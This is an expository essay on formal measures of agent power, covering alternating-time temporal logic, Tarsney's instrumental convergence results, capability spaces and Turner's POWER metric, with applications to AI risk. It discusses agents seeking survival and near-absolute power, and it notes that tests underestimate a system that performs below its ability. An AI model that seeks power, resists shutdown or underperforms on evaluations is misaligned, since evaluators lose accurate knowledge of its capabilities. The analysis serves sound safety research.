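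The descriptions are built from "next", "always" and "until", but the original language cannot express that a group A cannot avoid "p until q". This statement means that A cannot enforce the opposite, which is that either q never happens or p fails before q happens. In the earlier logics, one can treat these two cases separately. But a group may be able to ensure that one or the other occurs without being able to ensure either one in particular, because its opponents decide which. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby prove this limit of the original language in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* and add an operator, "release", that can express the missing statement.

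### The train and the gate

The main example in Alur and colleagues' paper has two players, a train and the controller of a gate at a railway crossing. They take turns, so in each state only one of them has a choice.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| outside | train | outside, requesting |
| requesting | controller | permission granted, outside (request denied), requesting (decision delayed) |
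| permission granted | train | in gate, outside |
| in gate | controller | in gate, outside |

To find the states from which the train can ensure that it eventually enters, we can work backwards from the target:

1. Put the target states in a set.
2. Add every state from which the player can force the next state to be in the set, whatever the others do.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

Here the set starts with "in gate". The first round adds "permission granted", because it is the train's turn there and the train can enter. The second round adds nothing, because the controller can deny or delay at "requesting", and the train can only stay or make a request from "outside". The algorithm then stops, so the train can ensure entry only from "permission granted" and "in gate".

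A variant of the algorithm finds the states from which the controller can keep the train out forever. It starts with the three states in which the train is outside the gate and removes any from which the controller cannot keep the next state in the set. It removes "permission granted" because the train may enter from there. The other two remain because "outside" can only lead to one of them, and the controller can always refuse a train that is "requesting".

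The next table shows the powers of both players over the event that the train is in the gate now or later.

| State | For the train | For the controller |
|---|---|---|
| outside | preventable, not ensurable | preventable, not ensurable |
| requesting | preventable, not ensurable | preventable, not ensurable |
| permission granted | controllable | unavoidable, not ensurable |
| in gate | inevitable | inevitable |

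Until the controller grants permission, each player has a veto over the train's entry, as in the button example with the override. Once the controller grants permission, it can no longer prevent entry. The train then controls entry, since it can either enter or give up its permission and stay outside.

Control can also pass from the train to the controller. Once the train is in the gate, the controller decides whether it ever leaves. Even a request gives the controller the choice of granting permission or withholding it for ever. Without a request, the controller cannot ensure that it ever grants permission. Because its operators can be nested, ATL can express that the train can bring about a state in which the controller controls whether permission is given.

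In these results, the controller may refuse every request for ever. Alur and colleagues consider two fairness assumptions that restrict it. Under the weaker one, the controller cannot leave a request standing for ever without granting it, but it can still avoid granting any request by denying each one promptly. Under the stronger one, a controller that faces requests infinitely often must grant them infinitely often. The train can then ensure entry from anywhere by asking until it gets permission. Like the "assume" operation on Cartesian frames, these assumptions remove some of the environment's behaviours, so the train gains power although its own moves are the same.

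The backward algorithm takes much less computation than comparing strategies. A player with two moves in each of 30 states has over a billion strategies, even if we count only those that depend on the current state alone, and the algorithm doesn't have to list them. For a fixed ATL formula, its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the game. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that this number may grow exponentially with the number of players. For example, ten players with two moves each produce 1,024 combinations of moves in a single state.

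Strategies that depend only on the current state are enough for any single ATL goal, but not always for two goals together. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of a robot that can clean or make a delivery, returning to the same starting state after each. Without memory, the robot makes the same choice every time, so it can ensure that it eventually does either one of the tasks, but not both.

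### When both sides move at once

In the train game, the controller can prevent the train from entering in exactly those states where the train cannot ensure entry. Alur and colleagues note that all turn-based games have this property, called determinacy, which means that for any event, either a group can ensure it or the remaining players can prevent it.

The backward algorithm shows why this is so when the event is reaching a target. At any state the algorithm leaves out of the set, if it is the player's turn, all the player's moves lead to states outside the set. If it is an opponent's turn, the opponent has at least one move that leads to a state outside the set. The opponents can therefore keep the game outside the set for ever, so it never reaches the target.

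This argument fails when both sides move at once. Leaving a state out then means only that, for each move of the player, the opponents have some reply that leads outside the set. The right reply may depend on the player's move, which the opponents cannot see when they choose theirs.

In matching pennies, for example, where the first player wants a match and the second wants a mismatch, the algorithm adds the starting state to neither player's set. Alur and colleagues use a game of the same form to show that "A cannot avoid X" does not imply that the others can ensure X.

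### Who sees whose move

A second player in matching pennies who could see the first player's coin could ensure a match or a mismatch at will. One way to represent this is to give the second player more moves. Alur and colleagues describe a process that sets a variable *x* to true or false, while the environment sets another variable, *y*. If the environment chooses *y* independently, it has two moves and cannot ensure that the variables stay equal. If it can react to *x*, it has four moves, one for each way of making *y* depend on *x*, and can keep the variables equal forever. These four moves correspond to the four strategies of the agent that sees the weather before deciding about the umbrella. Both versions allow the same histories, so a list of possible histories does not show that the environment has more power in the second.

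*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) attaches an order of players to each operator of the logic. In every state, the players choose in that order, and each sees the moves of those who came before. In one example, *a* and *b* play a version of matching pennies that *b* wins if their choices match, while a third player, *c*, has moves that make no difference. In standard ATL, *b* cannot ensure a win. With the order *a*, *b*, *c*, player *b* can ensure one by copying *a*. If *b* moves before *a*, then *a* can ensure a win instead.

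Once the order is fixed, exactly one side can ensure its goal. Suppose that *a* moves first. Then *b* can ensure a match if, for every move of *a*, some move of *b* produces a match. Otherwise, *a* has some move after which no move of *b* produces a match, so *a* can ensure a mismatch. Newman and colleagues show that the same reasoning works for any number of players and for games with many steps.

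In standard ATL, a group can ensure something only if it could do so when moving first. An event is therefore unavoidable for A exactly when the others could ensure it if they moved after A and saw A's moves. In matching pennies the others don't see A's move, so they cannot ensure the event even though A cannot prevent it.

Several other results in the paper concern the value of moving late. A group never loses power when its members see more of their opponents' moves. The order in which teammates move doesn't matter as long as each member still sees the same opponents' moves. For events this logic can describe, it also doesn't matter whether a player learns an opponent's entire strategy in advance or just sees the opponent's move in each state.

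If a single-step game is determined when everyone moves at once, changing the order of moves doesn't change which events each group can ensure. The off button with an override is such a game. The agent can ensure "on" by overriding, so the operator would gain no control by seeing the agent's move before deciding whether to press. Better information can restore control only if the operator has an effective reply to each of the agent's moves, and no reply is effective against an override.

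### Knowing which strategy to use

Moving second is useful only to a player who sees the first move. Jamroga describes a bank vault whose code is either 0 or 1. The guard sets the code in the morning, and a robber later enters a digit. The right digit opens the vault and the wrong one sets off an alarm. In standard ATL, the robber can ensure that the vault opens, because one of his strategies is to enter whichever digit the guard set. But the robber doesn't know the code, so he cannot follow this strategy.

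Adding an operator for knowledge doesn't help if the definition of a strategy stays the same. Before the guard sets the code, the robber knows exactly what state the game is in, so the extended logic implies that he knows he can open the vault.

The usual remedy is to count only uniform strategies, in which a player makes the same move in any two situations they cannot tell apart. The robber has no uniform strategy that guarantees success, and the guard has no strategy that guarantees the robber's failure, since the robber may guess correctly. The game is matching pennies again, even though the players take turns.

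Hidden information can also remove the power to prevent something. In an example from Jamroga's book, two robots push a carriage in opposite directions around a track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. If only the first robot pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, or 2 to 0. If only the second pushes, it moves the other way, and if both push or both wait, it stays where it is. When the carriage starts at 0, the first robot cannot force it to any other position, because the second robot can always copy what the first does. But the first robot can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting when the carriage is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2.

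Now suppose the first robot cannot tell position 0 from position 2. If it always waits, the second robot can push the carriage from 0 to 2 and then to 1. If it always pushes, the carriage goes straight from 0 to 1 whenever the second robot waits. Remembering past observations doesn't help. The first robot has the same physical abilities as before, but it can no longer prevent the carriage from reaching position 1.

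In other cases the agent has a strategy that would work but cannot identify it. One of Jamroga's examples is a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit two diseases, each with its own treatment. Giving the first treatment is a uniform strategy, and if the patient has the first disease, it succeeds. The doctor knows that one of the two treatments will work, but not which one. Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability, which we can state for preventing an event:

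1. Some plan would prevent the event, but it may require different moves in situations that look the same to the agent.
2. The agent has a plan that it can carry out and that would in fact prevent the event.
3. The agent knows that it has such a plan.
4. There is a particular plan that the agent knows will prevent the event.

Each level implies the ones before it. The robot that confuses two positions is at the first level for the carriage reaching position 1. The doctor is at the third level for the patient not being cured at the next step and, given time for a blood test, at the fourth level for the patient never being cured. An outside observer who knows the diagnosis might say, at the second level, that the doctor "can" cure the patient immediately. This would be true but a poor guide to what the doctor will achieve. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) describes a similar gap in a game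 where a demon cuts the edges of a network to stop a runner. The demon may have a winning strategy and yet be unable to apply it, because he cannot know where the runner is.

For groups, it also matters whose knowledge counts. In another of Jamroga's examples, a company cannot tell whether the market is bad, good for small firms, or an oligopoly. One adviser can recognise an oligopoly and another a bad market. When the market is good for small firms, neither adviser alone can identify a plan that is sure to succeed, but together they can, because between them they can rule out the other two possibilities.

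### Why hidden information defeats the algorithm

The backward algorithm relies on the principle that an agent can ensure a goal if it can ensure reaching a state from which it can ensure the goal. This principle can fail when information is hidden. Suppose the doctor orders a blood test, reads the result, and then returns to the patient, but remembers nothing and acts only on what is visible at the moment. While reading the result, the doctor knows which treatment would work. When the doctor returns, everything looks as it did at the start, so a uniform strategy must prescribe ordering the test again. The doctor can reach a state in which they know a plan that would succeed, but no single uniform strategy covers both steps. Because a uniform strategy must prescribe the same move in every state that looks the same, we cannot build it one state at a time.

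Agents without memory have finitely many strategies, so a computer can in principle check them all. Jamroga shows that finding one that works is still NP-hard, even for one agent trying to reach one kind of state, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Researchers are still working out the exact difficulty for systems with compact descriptions. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) revisits an earlier classification, using memoryless uniform strategies because they are relevant to practical verification tools.

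Alur and colleagues show that, with perfect memory, the question is decidable for a single agent in a turn-based game, although deciding it can take exponential time. For cooperating agents with different information it is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every game. They based the undecidability result on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) later published a full proof.

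The undecidable question in Dima and Ţiplea's proof is whether two players, acting together, can avoid an error state for ever. The proof starts with an arbitrary Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and constructs a game with three players from it. The third player's choices split the game into many possible histories, each of which represents a cell of the machine's tape or a border between cells. The first two players see different features of the state. Each must make the same move in histories that look the same to that player, and this requirement carries information from one cell to the next. The pair can avoid the error state only by reproducing the machine's computation correctly, step by step. They can therefore avoid it for ever exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

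Particular games, and even whole classes of them, may still be easy to solve. In *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove that the question is decidable for some of these classes, including games with hierarchical observation, where we can rank the players so that each sees at least as much as the next. We cannot rank the two players in Dima and Ţiplea's game this way, since each sees something the other doesn't.

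### Strategies that no rational agent would use

An agent may know how to prevent something and still have no reason to do it. In *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025) add preferences over histories to concurrent game structures. One strategy dominates another if the agent strictly prefers its result whatever the other players do. A group has a rational capability to ensure an event if it can do so with strategies that are not dominated for any of its members.

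In one example, two cars meet at a crossing. Each can go or wait, and they collide if both go at once. Each driver most wants to get across and least wants a collision. A car can rationally avoid a collision at the next step by waiting. If the other car then crosses, the remaining car can still prevent its own crossing by waiting for ever. But going is now safe, and the driver prefers it whatever the other car does, so waiting for ever is dominated. The car's crossing is therefore preventable in the ordinary sense, but not rationally preventable.

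An agent can ensure in the ordinary sense anything it can ensure rationally, because the definition of rational capability only removes the agent's own dominated strategies. Opponents may still play dominated strategies, so a rational capability guarantees the outcome whatever they do, even if they act against their own interests.

This definition may better predict what an agent will do, but it makes the agent's power depend on its preferences. If the driver of the remaining car preferred to stay at the crossing, waiting forever would no longer be dominated, and the car could rationally prevent its own crossing with the same moves available. Rational capability therefore cannot provide the goal-independent measure of power that a test of instrumental convergence needs.

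## Power as the range of lotteries an agent can produce

A list of the events an agent can ensure leaves out probabilities. As in the example of the faulty relay, an agent can gain a great deal of influence without being able to guarantee anything new, and the list would not show the gain. Tarsney instead defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can produce, and asks whether agents with unknown goals would tend to choose positions that offer a wider range.

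### Trees and random agents

Tarsney uses finite decision trees and models the behaviour of other agents as chance. A position is the part of the tree still ahead of the agent.

The agent may randomise, so if it can produce two lotteries, it can also produce any mixture of them. With three outcomes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents one outcome occurring for certain. The lotteries available in a position form a region of the triangle without holes or dents. With four outcomes, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron.

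A utility function represents the agent's final goals by giving each outcome a number from 0 to 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. A position's value to the agent is the expected utility of the best lottery available in it, and the agent chooses the position with the highest value.

To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The probability distribution must meet three conditions:

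- It is symmetric: swapping utilities among the outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- It is regular: every region of possible utility functions with non-zero volume has some positive probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals.

A random agent maximises expected utility with a utility function drawn in this way, and chooses at random between equally good options. The conditions allow many distributions. The utilities might be independent, or almost every agent might have one favourite outcome and care little about the rest, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite.

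Suppose a relation ranks position S above position T, and a random agent must choose between them. The relation is weakly instrumentally convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose S as T, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose S, and absolutely convergent if it chooses S with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every pair the relation ranks and every distribution that meets the three conditions.

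Tarsney proposes four relations of this kind. A permutation here is a relabelling of the outcomes, applied to every lottery in a set.

| Relation | S gives more power than T if | Strongest convergence in Tarsney's propositions |
|---|---|---|
| inclusion | S offers every lottery that T offers, and others too | strict (Proposition 1) |
| interiority | every lottery in T lies in the interior of S's set | absolute (Proposition 2) |
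| permuted inclusion | S offers every lottery in some permutation of T's set, and others too | weak (Proposition 3) |
| permuted interiority | some permutation of T's set lies in the interior of S's set | strict (Proposition 4) |

### More lotteries

If S offers everything that T offers, no agent can do worse by choosing S. To prove Proposition 1, Tarsney must also show that some agents do better. Take a lottery that S offers and T doesn't. Because T's set has no holes or dents, a flat surface can separate this lottery from T's set, and that surface corresponds to a utility function on which the lottery has higher expected utility than anything in T. This remains true if the utilities change slightly, so by regularity a random agent has a positive probability of strictly preferring S. The other agents either prefer S or are indifferent, and half of the indifferent ones choose S, so the overall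 probability of choosing S is above one half.

It may be well below 1, though. In the exits example, an agent in the hall can produce every lottery over the four final states, while an agent in the left-hand room can only reach A. An agent that likes A best gains nothing from being in the hall rather than the left-hand room.

If T's best lottery lies in the interior of S's set, that set also contains every lottery close to it. By choosing S, the agent can therefore shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally strictly prefers S to T, so a random agent chooses S with probability 1.

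This proof depends on what "interior" means. Tarsney calls a point interior to a region if every point within some small distance of it is also in the region. This definition makes sense for lotteries if "every point" covers all assignments of numbers that add up to 1, including those with negative numbers, which are not lotteries. A lottery that gives some outcome probability zero is then never interior, because an arbitrarily small step from it can lead outside the triangle or tetrahedron.

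Two other readings of "interior" fail. If only nearby points that are lotteries counted, the set of all lotteries would be its own interior, and an agent that could produce every lottery would have more power than itself. If we instead judged each set within its own dimension, the midpoint of a line would be an interior point of the line, so a choice between o₁ and o₂ would rank above a coin toss between them. Proposition 2 would then be false, because an agent that cares only about o₃ is indifferent between those positions, and Tarsney's conditions allow such agents to have positive probability.

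On the reading that works, interiority can rank T below S only if every strategy in T leaves every outcome possible. So if an agent can rule out even one outcome in T, interiority never ranks T below any other position.

### Relabelling the outcomes

The two rooms in the exits example cannot be compared by inclusion or interiority. In the left-hand room the agent's only option is A with certainty, and in the right-hand room it can produce any lottery over B, C and D. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, and neither has an interior in the tetrahedron of all lotteries over the four states.

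Tarsney argues that a measure of power for agents with unknown goals shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. If we swap the labels A and B, the left-hand room offers the certainty of B, which is one of the lotteries in the right-hand room. The right-hand room therefore gives more power by permuted inclusion. If a random agent never finds two final states equally good, each state is its favourite with probability 1/4, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. If ties are possible, that probability can be lower, but it stays above 5/8.

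In this case a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. Proposition 3 promises only that it is at least as likely to do so, and Tarsney gives an example to show why:

| Choice | Chance of o₁ | Chance of o₂ | Chance of o₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping o₁ and o₂ turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery from going down. Going down also offers another lottery, so it gives more power than going up by permuted inclusion. But o₃ has the same probability in every lottery, so an agent goes up if it prefers o₁ and down if it prefers o₂, and each preference is equally likely. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

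However, Proposition 3 is too strong as Tarsney states it. The lotteries (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), which list the probabilities of o₁, o₂ and o₃, are permutations of each other. Permuted inclusion therefore ranks them equally, and weak convergence would require a random agent to choose each half the time. But the second lottery gives higher probabilities to two of the three outcomes, o₂ and o₃. If nearly every agent cares about only one outcome, and that outcome is equally likely to be any of the three, about two thirds of agents choose the second lottery.

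Tarsney's proof assumes that, by symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its permutation as to prefer the permutation to the set. Symmetry gives the two sets the same chance of being worth any given amount, but this doesn't imply that each has the same chance of being worth more than the other.

The assumption holds if the permutation only swaps outcomes in pairs. Making the same swaps in an agent's utility function then exactly reverses its preference between the two sets, and symmetry makes the original and altered functions equally likely. Turner and colleagues' version has this restriction. As Thorstad explains, one of their sets "contains a copy" of another only if a relabelling that swaps pairs of states puts the second inside the first. Tarsney's example and the exits each need only one swap, so the problem doesn't affect them.

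Under this restriction, we can no longer infer how two lotteries compare from how each compares with a third. Swapping the first two probabilities in (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) gives (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and then swapping the first and third gives (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). A random agent choosing between the lotteries before and after either swap is equally likely to choose each. But if it chooses between the first lottery and the last, it may choose the last with probability 2/3.

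Permuted interiority needs the same restriction. With this restriction, by Proposition 4, a random agent is more likely to choose S than T if a swapped copy of T lies in the interior of S's set. Any agent with goals prefers S to the copy. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer the copy to T as to prefer T to the copy. Agents that prefer the copy to T, or are indifferent between them, choose S. Some agents that slightly prefer T to the copy also choose S, because for them S improves on the copy by more than T does. The probability that a random agent chooses S is therefore more than half.

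Tarsney also claims in Proposition 4 that permuted interiority is not absolutely convergent. In the counterexample, an agent in one position can choose o₁ for certain or o₂ for certain, while the other position gives a 50/50 lottery over o₃ and o₄. An agent that prefers both o₃ and o₄ to o₁ and o₂ picks the lottery. Relabelling the outcomes turns the lottery into the midpoint of the line from o₁ to o₂. That line has no interior in the tetrahedron of lotteries over four outcomes, so permuted interiority doesn't rank the two positions, and the counterexample fails on the reading that Proposition 2 requires.

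A different example proves that the claim is still true. Let T be a fixed lottery that gives o₁ a 70% chance and each of the other three outcomes 10%. Let S start with 70% for o₂ and 10% for each of the others, and let the agent move up to five percentage points from one outcome to another. Swapping o₁ and o₂ puts T's lottery in the interior of the set of lotteries the agent can produce with S. An agent that cares only about o₁ still chooses T, because T gives o₁ a 70% chance and S gives it at most 15%.

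### Avoiding outcomes and bringing them about

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves (Proposition 5) that a ranking of power must leave some pairs unranked if it is to predict what random agents choose, because any ranking that covers every pair fails to be even weakly instrumentally convergent. The proof uses one pair of positions, which we can describe with four outcomes.

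In the first position, the agent picks one of the four outcomes to remove, and chance selects among the other three with equal probability. In the second, the agent picks one outcome and raises its probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Now consider an easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, and a hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

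| | Remove an outcome | Raise an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| expected utility if easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| expected utility if hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please removes the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please raises the probability of its favourite. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution that makes nearly all agents easy to please without favouring any outcome over another, and they also allow one that makes nearly all agents hard to please. So whichever position we rank higher, a random agent is more likely to choose the other under some permitted distribution. Ranking the positions as equally powerful doesn't solve the problem, because weak convergence would then require every distribution to make the two choices equally likely.

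For other utility functions, the result depends on the two middle outcomes in the agent's ranking. If the four utilities are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from best to worst, removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, and raising the probability of the best to 1/2 gives *a*/2 + (*b* + *c* + *d*)/6. The agent therefore prefers to remove the worst outcome exactly when *b* + *c* is greater than *a* + *d*, which means that the average utility of the two middle outcomes is more than halfway from the worst to the best. If the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this happens half the time.

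Tarsney considers one natural measure that would rank every pair of positions. It takes the highest probability the agent can give each event and averages these over all events. Here there are 16 events, including the empty one and the one that contains every outcome, and the average is 31/48 in both positions, so the measure treats them as equal. Being able to remove an outcome gives more power over events that contain three outcomes, while being able to raise an outcome's probability gives more power over events that contain just one, and these differences cancel.

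Comparing agents by what they can guarantee gives a different answer. An agent that can remove an outcome can prevent any one of the four, and can therefore ensure any event that contains the other three. An agent that can only raise an outcome's probability can't prevent any of them, because each keeps a probability of at least 1/6, so every event except the empty one is unavoidable for it. The first position is clearly more powerful by this standard, yet agents that are hard to please choose the second. We can infer from what an agent cannot prevent which probabilities it can reduce to zero, but not how far it can raise or lower the others.

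We could measure the power to avoid outcomes and the power to bring them about on one scale if we knew how often each would be useful. That depends on whether agents tend to find most outcomes acceptable or most outcomes bad. Tarsney mentions other relevant facts about agents' goals. If an agent's utilities are tightly clustered apart from a few extremes, it mostly wants influence over the extremes. If about half the outcomes are good and half are bad, it mostly wants to end up in the good half, and the very best and worst outcomes matter less.

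### Near-absolute power

These differences between agents matter less at the top of the ordering. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent in the hall of the exits example has absolute power over the four final states. An agent with absolute power can produce every lottery, so no other position is worth more to it, whatever its goals. Inclusion and permuted inclusion both rank absolute power above every position without it.

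Judging by guarantees gives the same result here. If the only unavoidable event is the one that contains every outcome, the agent can ensure each outcome and can therefore produce every lottery by mixing. In this extreme case, the unavoidable events determine exactly which lotteries the agent can produce.

Absolute power is unrealistic, but near-absolute power is worth almost as much, because slight changes to a position's lotteries change its value only slightly. If an agent can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.99, and its favourite outcome is worth 1, the position is worth at least 0.99 to it. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents, except those whose prospects are already very good and those that would lose a great deal by seeking it.

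The size of the temptation depends on what the agent would give up. Suppose it can gamble on gaining absolute power, where success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. An agent whose present position is worth 0.01 should accept if the chance of success is above 1%. An agent that is easy to please and can already remove the one outcome it dislikes has an expected utility of 1, so it should refuse any gamble that might fail.

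The relevance of these results to AI therefore depends partly on the circumstances one expects AI systems to face. If future systems have a good chance of near-absolute power, the incompleteness of the ordering may matter little. If they exist among many other powerful agents, gaining power usually means giving up some options and running risks, and most choices will be between positions that the relations don't rank. Tarsney thinks that in that case instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what AI systems will do. The definition also leaves open whether one agent's power comes at the expense of another's, which Tarsney leaves for later work.

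### The charge of triviality

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful by definition. Cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, but this does not show that superintelligent machines will probably dance the Macarena.

Tarsney agrees that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but denies that they are empty. The definition Gallow criticises depends on the agent's ends, so we can't tell who has power until we know what they want. We can specify the set of lotteries an agent can produce without knowing its ends, so we can use that set to test instrumental convergence.

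The propositions also have consequences for which risks agents will take. Suppose an agent can either accept position T or take a gamble that leads to S if it succeeds and to a bad outcome if it fails. If S is worth 0.9 to the agent, T 0.6, and the bad outcome 0, the agent should gamble when the chance of failure is below one third. Under interiority, S is always worth more than T, so every agent with goals will accept some risk to get S. Under simple inclusion, some agents will accept a risk to get S and others won't, but none will accept a risk to get T instead of S.

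Tarsney also replies that the propositions cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list, including survival. If an agent is destroyed, only one lottery can result. If the agent could have produced that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, and could also have produced at least one other, then survival gives it more power by inclusion. This requires some idealisation, since an agent's destruction may have effects that its inactivity would not.

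Similarly, an agent that receives free information can still act as if it hadn't, so it keeps all its old lotteries and may gain new ones by making its choice depend on what it learns. Tarsney connects this with Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Money, energy and computing power fit the framework less neatly, because they expand an agent's options in every direction only if they help with every possible end.

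These applications depend on gaining options without any drawbacks. Gallow notes that a larger menu of options takes more effort to choose from, and that having more options than others can cause resentment. In Tarsney's framework, we would have to include these drawbacks in the outcomes. The larger menu would then no longer contain all the lotteries in the smaller one, so inclusion could not rank them. The theorem would still be true, but it would apply to fewer choices.

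Tarsney accepts that real agents rarely, if ever, face choices that inclusion or interiority ranks exactly, but compares the propositions to Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never free. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because an idealised result is a good guide only when small departures from the ideal make little difference, and Proposition 5 shows that this isn't always so. When each position offers some lotteries that the other lacks, the choice between them may depend entirely on what kind of goals agents have.

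Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help a person achieve their ends, but becoming one takes time they may prefer to spend in other ways. Tarsney's gambles account for the risk of a pursuit, and one could also represent its other drawbacks in the tree. The propositions don't specify how large those drawbacks will be. Gallow's wider argument about what agents with random desires would do depends on the particular decisions they face.

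### Recovering the set from performance

*Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, a 2026 forum post, describes Roy Fox's related account of what an agent can do. An agent's capability space is the set of probability distributions its policies can produce over histories of the environment. Fox assumes that the agent can mix its policies and can produce the limit of any sequence of distributions in the set. One agent is more capable than another if its set contains the other's.

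Unlike Tarsney's sets, these contain distributions over whole histories, not just final outcomes. They also differ in including only distributions produced by policies that the agent can feasibly carry out. Limits on its memory, information, computing power or training may make a policy infeasible. For example, a winning strategy doesn't count if the agent can't compute it.

The post's main point is that we can also describe a capability space by how well the agent could do at every possible task. A task is a utility function over histories, and the agent's best performance is the highest expected utility it can achieve. That maximum excludes every distribution with a higher expected utility. For example, if the agent can give an outcome a probability of at most 1/3, the space contains no distribution that gives that outcome a higher probability. The maxima for all tasks together exclude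 every distribution outside the space, so they determine it completely.

Sometimes a few tasks are enough to determine which lotteries an agent can produce. For the agent that can remove one of four outcomes, the tasks are to make each outcome as probable as possible. It can reach at most 1/3 for each, and it can produce exactly the lotteries that give no outcome more than 1/3. For the agent that can raise an outcome, the tasks are to avoid each outcome as well as possible. It can't get any of them below 1/6, and it can produce exactly the lotteries that give every outcome at least 1/6.

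In other cases, we can't identify the set from tasks that consist of making a single event happen or not happen, even if we measure success in probabilities. Suppose two agents face three outcomes. The first can choose among the lotteries (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), or mix them. The second has the same three lotteries with the probabilities of the first two outcomes swapped. For every event, both agents can achieve the same highest and lowest probabilities. But if the outcomes are worth 1, 1/2 and 0, the first agent can achieve an expected utility of 2/3, and the second only 7/12. To identify the set, we therefore also need tasks on which an agent can partly succeed.

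The post suggests using this relationship to evaluate AI systems. Each test would narrow down what a system could do, and a safety requirement, such as being unable to steer the world into a certain region, would become a limit on the shape of its capability space. A finite number of tests normally leaves a set larger than the true one, which is a cautious error. But this holds only if the system performs as well as it can on each test. If it does worse, the test excludes distributions it can produce, and the evaluators will underestimate its power.

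## Power as average success over many goals

Tarsney's relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Turner and colleagues instead give every state a number, so that we can compare any two. The number measures how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible goals. This follows the dispositional view in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of ends. However, the average depends on how likely we assume each goal is, and different assumptions can reverse the ranking of two states.

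### The formula

Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- *s* is the agent's present state and γ is the discount rate.
- R is a reward function drawn at random from some probability distribution, and R(s) is the reward it gives to the present state.
- V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value, which is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards the agent can get from *s* when its reward function is R.
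- E stands for the average over all the reward functions that might be drawn.

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already in that state and cannot change its reward. If γ is 0.1 and all states are equally good, the present reward makes up 90% of the total value, so a formula that included it would mostly measure how good the present state is.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on a fixed scale. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards gets a total of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This total is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns both into 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the agent's expected future reward per step, and it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

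In the exits example, suppose we draw a reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the left-hand room, the agent moves to A and stays there. The value is R(left room) + γR(A) + γ²R(A) + ..., which the subtraction and scaling reduce to R(A). The average of R(A) is 1/2, so the left-hand room has a POWER of 1/2. From the right-hand room, the agent goes to whichever of B, C and D has the highest reward. The average of the highest of three draws is 3/4, so the right-hand room has a POWER of 3/4. Neither result depends on the discount rate, because the agent reaches its final state in one step.

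Each final state has a POWER of 1/2, since the agent has no more choices there. An agent that goes right and then takes an exit therefore gains POWER and then gives it up. Alexander Turner makes a similar point on his website, TurnTrout, about a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and burns the money. Whether the clown "gained power" has no clear answer, but the clown sought power by taking the money and threw power away by burning it. In the formal definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average.

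The hall's POWER depends on the discount rate. As γ approaches 0, only the next step matters, so the agent picks the room with the higher reward, and the hall's POWER approaches 2/3. As γ approaches 1, only the final state matters, and the agent can choose among four, so the hall's POWER approaches 4/5. The hall therefore ranks below the right-hand room for a very impatient agent and above it for a very patient one. In an example on TurnTrout, two housemates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year, which gives the first short-term power and the second long-term power.

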